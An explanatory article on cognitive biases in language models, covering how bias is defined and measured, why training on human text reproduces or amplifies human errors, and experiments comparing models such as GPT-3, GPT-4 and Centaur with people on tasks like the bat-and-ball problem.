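# Cognitive biases in AI systems that imitate human intuitive judgement

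## What is a cognitive bias, and how can a machine have one?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from whatever standard of correct judgement applies to the case, such as logic, probability theory, or the rule that irrelevant wording should make no difference. Psychologists have documented dozens of these biases in people since the 1970s. In the 2020s, researchers began running the same kinds of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, so they may pick up people's errors as well as their knowledge.

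### Bias, noise, ignorance and prejudice

Much of the field goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people judge probabilities using heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways. They compared these heuristics to the way people judge distance by sight. Nearer objects generally look sharper, so people use sharpness as a sign of nearness. But this leads them to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days.

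Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment that shows how a bias differs from other kinds of mistake. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer and not a lawyer. Half of the participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high for the participants who were told there were 70 engineers. The two halves gave nearly the same answers. Both estimated 50% even for a sketch with no useful information in it (a married man of 30, able and well liked).

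This error is a bias because it has a consistent direction, so it remains after averaging. Random error would have made some guesses too high and others too low, and the averages of the two conditions would still have been well apart. Ignorance doesn't explain the result either. When they had no sketch, the participants correctly answered 70% and 30%, so they had the figures and knew how to use them.

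In discussions of AI, "bias" more often means prejudice against a social group than cognitive bias. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026) reserves "cognitive bias" for a systematic tendency to deviate from some adopted standard of judgement. It distinguishes this from distortions in a dataset or an algorithm, and from discriminatory bias, which puts people or groups at an unjustified disadvantage. These kinds of bias can overlap, as when a stereotype serves as a shortcut in judgement. But a system that overprices a used car because somebody mentioned a large number has a cognitive bias without discriminating against any group.

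Five biases come up again and again in work on language models:

| Bias | Example | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring: a number with no bearing on the answer pulls the answer towards it | Asked first whether a car is worth more than £9,000, people price it higher than if the question had named £3,000 | An arbitrary number tells nobody what the car is worth |
| Framing effect: the choice changes when the same facts appear as gains or as losses | More patients accept an operation that 90 in 100 survive than one that kills 10 in 100 | Same facts, same choice |
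| Belief bias: an argument seems valid because its conclusion is believable | "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" | Validity depends on form (put "cats" for "roses") |
| Omission bias: harm from doing nothing seems preferable to equal or smaller harm from acting | A parent refuses a vaccine that kills 5 children in 10,000 and accepts a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 | Fewer deaths are better, however they come about |
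| Conjunction fallacy: two things together seem likelier than one of them alone | Told that Linda cares about social justice, people think her likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | The probability of A and B together never exceeds that of A |

Some of the norms in the last column are more secure than others. The one about Linda is a theorem, while the one about the vaccine is a moral position that some people reject. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has also long argued that many supposed biases are sensible rules of thumb for the problems people actually face.

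### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people feel the answer "10 cents" arrive at once. It is wrong. Call the price of the ball *x*; the bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the total would be right, but the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball.

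This is the first item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the second item, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting answer is 100. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, and the tempting answer is 24. Each item has an intuitive error, a specific wrong answer that people are tempted to give at once. A wrong answer therefore provides some evidence of how the person reached it, which makes these items more informative than ordinary sums.

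Frederick had several reasons for thinking that the tempting answers come to mind first. They outnumbered all other wrong answers. In the margins, he found "10 cents" crossed out next to "5 cents", but never the reverse. People who answered "10 cents" guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62%, which suggests that only the second group had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a similar problem with no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Education gives limited protection. Across 35 studies of 3,428 people, most of them American university students, 33% got none of the three items right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, just under half got all three right.

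### Two kinds of thinking

Psychologists commonly explain such results with two kinds of mental process. One is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, while the other is slow and deliberate and can check and overrule the first. Keith Stanovich and Richard West called them System 1 and System 2, and Kahneman later made the names famous. Frederick contrasts recognising one's maths teacher as she walks into the room, which happens automatically, with finding the square root of 19,163, which one has to work out. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* cautions that the names are a convenience and do not refer to two actual systems in the brain.

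Some of the older evidence comes from belief bias. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge whether arguments were logically valid, regardless of whether their conclusions were true. Participants accepted 80% of the arguments with believable conclusions and 33% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 41% of the invalid ones. Both logic and belief therefore affected the answers, as one would expect if two processes competed to produce them. Evans later found that belief influenced people more when they had to answer quickly.

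Psychologists who followed people through the test step by step found that many of those who solve the bat-and-ball problem start with the correct answer. This is a serious difficulty for the simple version of the account, in which everyone who solves it first thinks "10 cents" and then corrects it. Other people do stop and reflect but still end up wrong, sometimes because reflection only supplies reasons for their first answer and sometimes because they lack the arithmetic to find a better one. In later experiments, ordinary maths problems with no tempting wrong answer predicted people's other choices about as well as Frederick's items did, which suggests that a high score on the test reflects mathematical skill as well as a habit of second thoughts. Slow thinking can correct a quick error, but how often it does so, even in people, is much less clear than the two-system account implies.

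### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

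Developers set the network's numbers in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run the network over a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the numbers a little at a time to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with another question. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers, or on ratings of which of two answers people preferred. Human judgement enters at both stages, so Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, thought it likely that human biases would enter too.

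If a user asks a model the bat-and-ball question and requests only a number, the probabilities of "5" and "10" come from a single run of the network over the question. If the model first writes down the equation and solves it line by line, each line becomes part of the text that the next run processes, so the text already includes "2*x* = 0.10" when the model gives its answer. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. At first, users had to ask for them. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers; examples are OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" versions of Claude and Qwen. Researchers measure how long a model deliberated by counting its reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in its chain of thought.

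An answer from a single pass resembles System 1 thinking in people, quick and unchecked, and a written chain of thought resembles System 2. This is only an analogy, because the same network produces every token, whether in a guess or a proof, with no second mechanism, and only the text it works from changes.

Still, the analogy leads to predictions that experiments can test. If a model's single-pass answers resemble human intuition, its wrong answers should fall on the tempting number, as people's do, rather than be scattered. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) derived a second prediction that a model's biases should shrink as its chain of thought grows, if written reasoning works as deliberation is supposed to work in people. If that prediction failed, the result would need careful interpretation, because people often fail to correct their intuitive errors even when they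 reflect.

### Measuring bias in a model

The definition of a cognitive bias concerns only answers and the standard they are judged by, so a machine has a bias if its answers systematically depart from that standard, whatever goes on inside it. For problems with a right answer, such as the bat and the ball, researchers can count how often the model gives the intuitive wrong answer. Most judgements have no known right answer. For example, a marketing manager might reasonably decide to spend 40% or 60% of a budget on social media. But something irrelevant should not change her decision, and researchers can measure whether it does without knowing the right share.

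The usual method uses a pair of prompts. Malberg and colleagues built one for anchoring from this situation. The control version describes the manager's decision and asks "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?", with eleven options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version is the same, except that it asks "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" before that question. The model answers each version in a separate conversation so that neither answer can influence the other.

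The bias score turns the two sets of answers into one number. In the form that Kraishan uses, it is

*s* = *k* × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of answer options and the answers are option numbers. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, whichever makes *s* positive when the model moves in the direction that the bias predicts for people. Dividing by *n* − 1, the distance from the first option to the last, keeps the score between −1 and +1.

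In an invented example, a model chooses option 5.2 on average over ten runs of the control version, which corresponds to 42% of the budget. Over ten runs with the 87% question, it averages option 7.0, or 60%. People drift towards a high anchor, so *k* is +1 and *s* = (7.0 − 5.2)/10 = 0.18, which means the irrelevant question moved the model's choice by 18% of the scale. If the anchor is instead 12% and the treatment average is 4.0, *k* is −1 because people drift downwards, and *s* = −1 × (4.0 − 5.2)/10 = +0.12. The score is again positive because the model moved in the same direction as people do.

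The sign of *s* shows whether the model's answers shifted with the human pattern or against it, and its size, written |*s*|, shows how strongly the model reacted to something that should have had no effect. A model that moved away from the 87% anchor and averaged option 3.4 would score −0.18. That would not be a human-like bias, but the model would be exactly as sensitive to the irrelevant question as the one that scored +0.18. Averaging signed scores can hide this sensitivity. Two items with scores of +0.18 and −0.18 have a mean signed score of zero, which looks like perfect indifference, although their mean size is 0.18.

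Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. Kraishan's formula divides the shift between two answers by the length of the scale, while the score of Malberg and colleagues, in its most common form, divides it by the larger answer. On a seven-point scale, Kraishan's formula gives 0.33 for both a move from option 1 to option 3 and a move from option 5 to option 7. Malberg and colleagues' formula gives 0.67 for the first move and 0.29 for the second.

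Random noise tends to cancel out when signed scores are averaged, but it inflates the average absolute score. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that chose its options at random. Its scores averaged about zero, as they should for something with no bias. But its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 real models in the comparison, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. This happens because random answers to two versions of a question usually differ, and absolute values can't cancel out. Kraishan reduces the problem by drawing ten answers to each version and comparing the means, but a model that picked at random among eleven options would, by simple arithmetic, still show an average |*s*| of about 0.11.

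## Why would a system trained to imitate people copy their errors?

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next token in a text, whether or not the text is true. If a document continues with a mistake, training makes that mistake more probable in similar settings, just as it would a correct proof.

### What training rewards

Developers measure the mismatch between a model and its training text with cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when *q* is 1, 0.69 when *q* is 0.5, and 4.61 when *q* is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text.

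Suppose the bat-and-ball question occurs many times in that text, and that a share *p* of the writers answer "10 cents" while the rest answer "5 cents". If the model gives "10 cents" a probability of *q*, its average loss on the question is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only where *q* = *p*. The loss rises on either side of that point, so it is lowest when the model's probability of giving the wrong answer equals the share of writers who gave it.

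The result holds for any number of possible answers. If answer *i* has a share *pᵢ* in the data and a probability *qᵢ* in the model, the average loss is

−Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

The first sum on the right depends only on the data, so training can't change it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when every *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*.

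If 55% of writers give the wrong answer (*p* = 0.55), a model that matches them has an average loss of 0.69. A model that had worked out the algebra and gave "5 cents" a probability of 99% would have an average loss of 2.54, and further training would push it back towards the error. A model that gave the wrong answer a probability of 99% would have a lower loss, 2.08, because slightly more writers give that answer. A perfect imitator therefore makes the error exactly as often as its sources do. Real models only approximate this because they have limited capacity and limited training data.

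### Sampling and taking the likeliest answer

How often the model makes the intuitive error depends on how the program picks an answer from the model's probabilities. If the program samples, choosing each answer with its assigned probability, the model in the example makes the error in 55% of runs. If the program always picks the most likely answer, the same model with the same probabilities makes the error in 100% of runs.

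Many programs work between the two, using a setting called temperature (*T*). They raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the error rate in the example stays at 55%. At 0.5 it is 60%, at 0.1 it is 88%, and it approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero.

The same rule can remove an error. If only 45% of the writers had said "10 cents" and the rest had given the correct answer, a program that took the likeliest answer would never say "10 cents". But an error can be the likeliest answer without a majority, for example if 40% of writers give the intuitive error, 35% give the correct answer and the other 25% give various other numbers. Ordinary slips are less of a problem, because they scatter. On a long multiplication that most people get wrong in their own ways, the correct product may still be the most common answer. Imitating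 people and then picking the likeliest answer therefore tends to remove scattered errors and make shared ones more frequent. This may be one reason why GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave intuitive errors more often than people do.

### A network with slightly biased teachers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports this hardening in an image-recognition network. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second each, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, yet participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small but statistically reliable bias.

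The researchers trained the network on these 5,000 answers and ran it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad. When they trained the network on the correct labels instead, it reached 96% accuracy with almost no bias, so the bias came from the human answers. The network trained on human answers was slightly more accurate than the participants, at 66% against 63%, but its bias was about five times as large. This would be expected if the participants' individual errors largely cancelled out in training and their shared bias did not.

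Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network relied on the bias because the human labels were noisy, and they tested this with two artificial sets of labels. One set had the correct labels, except that 3% were switched to "more sad". The network trained on these had a bias of 3%, no more than its data. In the other set, the labels were random, except that 53% of them were "more sad". The network trained on those labelled every array "more sad".

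The derivation above explains the second result. The faces carry no information about random labels, so the best estimate of the probability of "more sad" is 0.53 for every array, and a classifier that outputs the more likely label will give the same answer each time. Always answering "more sad" also scores best, because it matches 53% of the labels, whereas answering "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%. So amplification should be worst on hard questions where people's answers are inconsistent, because the details of those questions help the network least.

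The bias then spread to people. Another 50 participants judged new arrays, saw the network's answer after each judgement, and could change their own. When they disagreed with the network, they changed their answer 33% of the time. More tellingly, the share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's answer rose from 49.9% in the baseline trials to 61% in the last block of trials with the network. Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no reliable change in their first answers, and they changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements.

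Some of this amplification came from the participants' respect for AI. When the researchers presented the network as another human participant, the last-block figure was 55%. AI advice can also improve people's judgements. In a separate task, where people estimated the percentage of moving dots going to the right, working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. These were simple perceptual tasks with purpose-built networks, so the figures don't carry over to chatbots, although the arithmetic behind the amplification still applies.

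### A language model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. They collected the records of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and rewrote them as plain text describing what each participant saw and did. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on this text, computing the loss only on the tokens that recorded a participant's choice. Training therefore rewarded the model, which they named Centaur, only for matching what people chose, whether or not the choice was sensible.

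Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held out of training. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. The specialised models included a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning problems, a subject the researchers had kept out of Centaur's training.

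Centaur also reproduced a human weakness in an experiment on predicting moves in economic games. Participants had predicted other people's moves much better than those of an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur showed the same gap, with 64% accuracy on human moves and 35% on artificial ones. In another task, which separates people who repeat whatever choice was last rewarded from people who plan ahead, simulated runs of Centaur included both types and mixtures of the two. This fits the derivation, in which the best imitator reproduces the whole distribution of answers rather than the answers of an average person.

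Other researchers doubt that Centaur behaves like a person when it makes its own choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting a person's next choice from a record of their earlier ones can be easy. In one of their tasks, a player picks between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A trivial model that predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds. But if that model plays the game itself, it will stick with one machine long after the swap.

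Namazova and colleagues found a similar weakness in Centaur. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when they gave it its own choices instead of the learner's, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. They sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so always choosing the most likely answer can't be the cause. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur also kept following outdated rules far more than people do.

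The two teams even disagree about a task that was in Centaur's training data. In the horizon task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues compared how often it chose the better option in short and long games, and did not find the human pattern. Both findings may be correct, since the teams used different measures, but similar total earnings are weak evidence that a model makes decisions as people do.

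*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur follows task instructions. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which it fitted people best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed the new instruction would have stopped resembling the participants, but Centaur still fitted their choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two. People's choices form patterns, such as runs of repeats or alternations, and a model can use these to predict choices without any information about the task.

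Centaur fit people best with the original text, so the wording of the task had some effect. Burr, a researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or otherwise.

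A model can learn the pattern of a human error without having whatever causes it in people, so copying is easier than it would be if the model needed a human-like mind. But the copied error may not appear in the same situations as the human one. If people fall for an anchor because of some feature of their memory or attention, they will fall for new kinds of anchor too. A model that has learned only what anchored answers look like might not, or it might shift its answers in situations where people would not.

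### When the crowd supplies the norm

In all these experiments the researchers could tell errors from correct answers, or at least compare a model with a known pattern. This is harder to do with moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model fine-tuned on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Delphi's answers could change with the details of a situation. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please one's child as wrong.

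Human judges agreed with 92% of Delphi's answers on test items. This is a good result for an imitator, but agreement can't reveal errors that the judges share. If most judges think it is worse to cause five deaths by vaccinating than to allow ten by not vaccinating, a model with the same omission bias will score higher than one without it. People dispute whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and training on majority opinion gives the model the majority's answer without anybody having argued for it.

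### Which people does the model imitate?

People write "10 cents" in answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but they also write textbooks, worked solutions and articles about why that answer is wrong. A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, so it learns to match the probabilities for a particular context rather than for people in general.

In the earlier example, suppose that two thirds of the answers in the training text come from casual conversations, where 80% are wrong, and one third come from textbooks, where 5% are wrong. The overall error rate is still (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 5%) = 55%. But a perfect imitator will be wrong 80% of the time when the text before the question looks like casual chat and 5% when it looks like a textbook. A developer who wants correct answers can try to make the model imitate the more reliable writers, which is roughly what much of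 fine-tuning does.

The bat-and-ball problem is so famous that text about it usually includes the solution, so models have probably learned the correction rather than the error. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, what the problem was and how researchers use it. The model gave the tempting answer, explained the error, solved the equation and named Kahneman's book. Nighojkar and colleagues conclude that such familiar items are a poor test of reasoning, and that applies to a model's successes as much as to its failures.

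Written corrections are much scarcer for everyday judgements. A used-car listing, for example, won't usually include a note that the seller's opening number pulled the price up. People rarely notice that an anchor or a choice of words has affected them, so what they write usually contains only the biased judgement. If this is right, models should lose the biases that people write about as puzzles sooner than those that people show without noticing.

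The best-known early evidence that models learn popular mistakes is *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. They chose questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (the popular answer is arthritis). They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although they did better on most other tests of the time. This makes sense if the larger models had learned the popular falsehoods better.

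That pattern didn't last. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions after pretraining alone, but improved greatly after fine-tuning on human ratings. This suggests that the pretrained model had the knowledge to give better answers but didn't reliably use it, though it doesn't show which stage of training matters most for cognitive biases. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a few simple rules could find the right option in the multiple-choice version almost 80% of the time without using the question. A high score on that version is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped repeating popular mistakes. The test's makers released a revised version the same year.

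Some researchers want models to reproduce human errors. A psychologist testing an experiment on simulated participants, for example, needs a model that gives each wrong answer about as often as people do. Nighojkar and colleagues call this the full reasoning spectrum problem. They recruited 60 people and showed them short arguments, including fallacies, syllogisms and stories that invited stereotyping. In the fast phase, participants read the premise, solved a riddle as a distraction, and then judged the conclusion under time pressure. In the slow phase, they saw the whole argument again and had two minutes to think. They chose among six answers, from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true", and each of the 45 items received 30 fast and 30 slow judgements.

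The researchers then asked several language models the same questions ten times each. The models were fairly good at picking the majority answer, and about as good for fast judgements as for slow ones, but the spread of their answers was far from the human spread. To bring it closer, the researchers told each model to answer as ten different characters, such as someone organised and responsible or someone anxious and stressed, and gave more weight to the characters whose answers improved the match. On the six-option questions, this matched people at least as well as plain prompting did, and much better for some models. Llama and Mistral, two families of open models, came closer to people than OpenAI's models did.

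The result is modest because there were only 45 items and the researchers fitted the weights to human answers, although they tested them on items left out of the fitting. It does illustrate the point about context, since a one-line description of a character was enough to change which answers the models gave, without any training on the participants' answers. It also shows that a model that has learned from many different people doesn't automatically reproduce their variety when a program queries it.

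### Errors that people don't make

Training on prediction can also produce errors that were never in the training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that one should study a language model in terms of the task it was trained to do, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not affect the answer.

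In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical and works the same way for any message. GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when it was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, the corresponding figures were 97% and 53%. When given 29 letters to count, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that is much more common in text.

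GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common in internet text as ciphers that shift each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place version, but decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31.

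Bayes' rule can illustrate how this happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that the network has processed the cipher imperfectly and the letters favour the correct message over another message by 4 to 1. If the other message is 10 times as probable as a piece of English, the combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the wrong one. With clear enough evidence from the letters, the text probabilities would hardly matter, which is why the effect appears on tasks that are difficult for a model. GPT-4 relied on background frequencies that it should have ignored, which is the opposite of the error that Tversky and Kahneman found in the engineers and lawyers problem, where participants ignored background frequencies that they should have used.

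These errors are cognitive biases, but not human ones, since a person who can count to 30 can also count to 29. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests designed for people will tend to miss such weaknesses, because they cover only the kinds of errors people make.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tasks with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did much better overall than earlier ones, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. On the standard tests, unlike earlier models, it did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse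 alphabetical order.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed its length, which gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty. When they asked for acronyms made from the first letter of each word, o1 was right every time, and with the second letter of each word it was right 99.9% of the time. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version, the rarer task, which accuracy alone would have suggested was no harder for it.

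## Do language models make the same errors as people?

A language model can be wrong as often as people are but make different errors, so researchers have to give both the same questions and compare their wrong answers as well as their scores. Problems that have an intuitive wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem, are well suited to this.

### New versions of the bat and the ball

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski made the best-known early comparison between language models and people in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), and extended it to OpenAI's newer models in 2023. They prepared 150 problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, 50 for each of its three items. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, the potato costs $1 more than the camera, and the task is to find the camera's price. The correct answer is 20 cents, and the tempting answer is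 40. In another, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to find how long it took to fill half the cave. The correct answer is 59 days, and the tempting answer is 30.

Earlier researchers gave GPT-3 only Frederick's three original items, and three answers are too few for meaningful statistics. Those items are also so famous that a model may have learned the answers from its training text.

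Hagendorff and colleagues recruited 500 people online, gave each of them one problem of each type, and excluded 45 who said they had used a language model or some other help. The rest got 38% of the problems right, close to the 41% in Frederick's much larger sample, so the new versions were about as hard as the originals. The researchers then sorted all the answers, from people and models, into three groups:

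| Who answered | Intuitive error | Correct | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-3-babbage (small) | under 5% | 15% | about 80% |
| GPT-3-curie (larger) | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (largest) | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% |

The small models' wrong answers followed no consistent pattern. On the question about the bats, GPT-1 answered "a lot" and GPT-3-babbage answered about 10 days. Even their correct answers look accidental, because nearly all of them came on problems like the one about widgets, where a model can get the right answer by repeating the question's most frequent number.

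The intuitive error became common only in models large enough to understand the question. In that sense it was a sign of progress, since a system has to understand much of a problem before the intuitive answer can mislead it. But davinci-003 made the error more often than people did, perhaps partly because Hagendorff and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of zero.

Inability to do the arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for davinci-003's errors. In an earlier version of the paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the words that made the intuitive answer wrong. When the potato cost $1, rather than $1 more than the camera, simple subtraction gave the right answer, and davinci-003 was right every time. When they removed the doubling from problems like the one about the bats, it was right 98% of the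 time. So the model could do the easy sum, and it apparently did the same sum when the question called for a harder one. Psychologists give much the same explanation of why people say "10 cents". Two open models not made by OpenAI, BLOOM and LLaMA, also gave intuitive answers, to 56% and 63% of the questions.

The pattern ended abruptly with ChatGPT. Both ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working before they answered, which accounts for some of the improvement. Practice on similar problems may account for another part. Every problem of the bat-and-ball type can be solved by subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the result, whatever its nouns and numbers. A model trained on many copies of the famous version and its solution could learn this rule without becoming better at resisting new kinds of trap. Models can learn such rules quickly. After two solved examples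 of the widget type, davinci-003's accuracy on other problems of that type rose from 2% to 92%. Hagendorff and colleagues also published all of their problems, so later models may have been trained on them.

Their test of semantic illusions, which are questions with a hidden false assumption, is less open to this objection. One example is "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" The questions need no arithmetic, and each of the 50 contains a different mistake, so no single rule solves them. The researchers also checked whether the model knew the relevant fact. If it answered "Gaudí" when asked for the architect of the Sagrada Família in Madrid, they asked it in a fresh conversation where the church was, and counted the first answer as an intuitive error only if the model knew it was in Barcelona.

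People fell for 64% of the illusions and caught 26%. Davinci-003 fell for 72% and caught 18%. On 50 questions, a gap of eight percentage points is four questions, which is weak evidence that the model was any worse than people. The improvement in later models is much clearer, with ChatGPT-3.5 catching 74% of the illusions and ChatGPT-4 catching 88%.

### Believable conclusions and four cards

Belief bias allows a closer comparison because researchers can vary an argument's validity separately from the believability of its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, believability affected people's judgements more when the argument was invalid. Participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

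In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (released in 2022, expanded in 2024), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the believability of a conclusion affects how language models judge an argument's validity. A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion would be "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; so whales can walk". The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is false, as is the first premise. Like people, the models judged validity more accurately when logic and belief pointed the same way. The models' confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to answer.

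They also used the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In its usual form, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back. People do far better when a rule with the same logic is familiar, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. They then check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

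Like people, the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. But large models did much better than people overall on this task, and their mistakes followed a different pattern. Comparing only how much realistic rules helped would not have revealed this difference in mistakes.

### Surveys of many biases

These experiments cover a handful of biases. Malberg and colleagues generated a thousand tests for each of 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. They found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. To know whether a model is more biased than people are, we would also need people's answers to the same tests.

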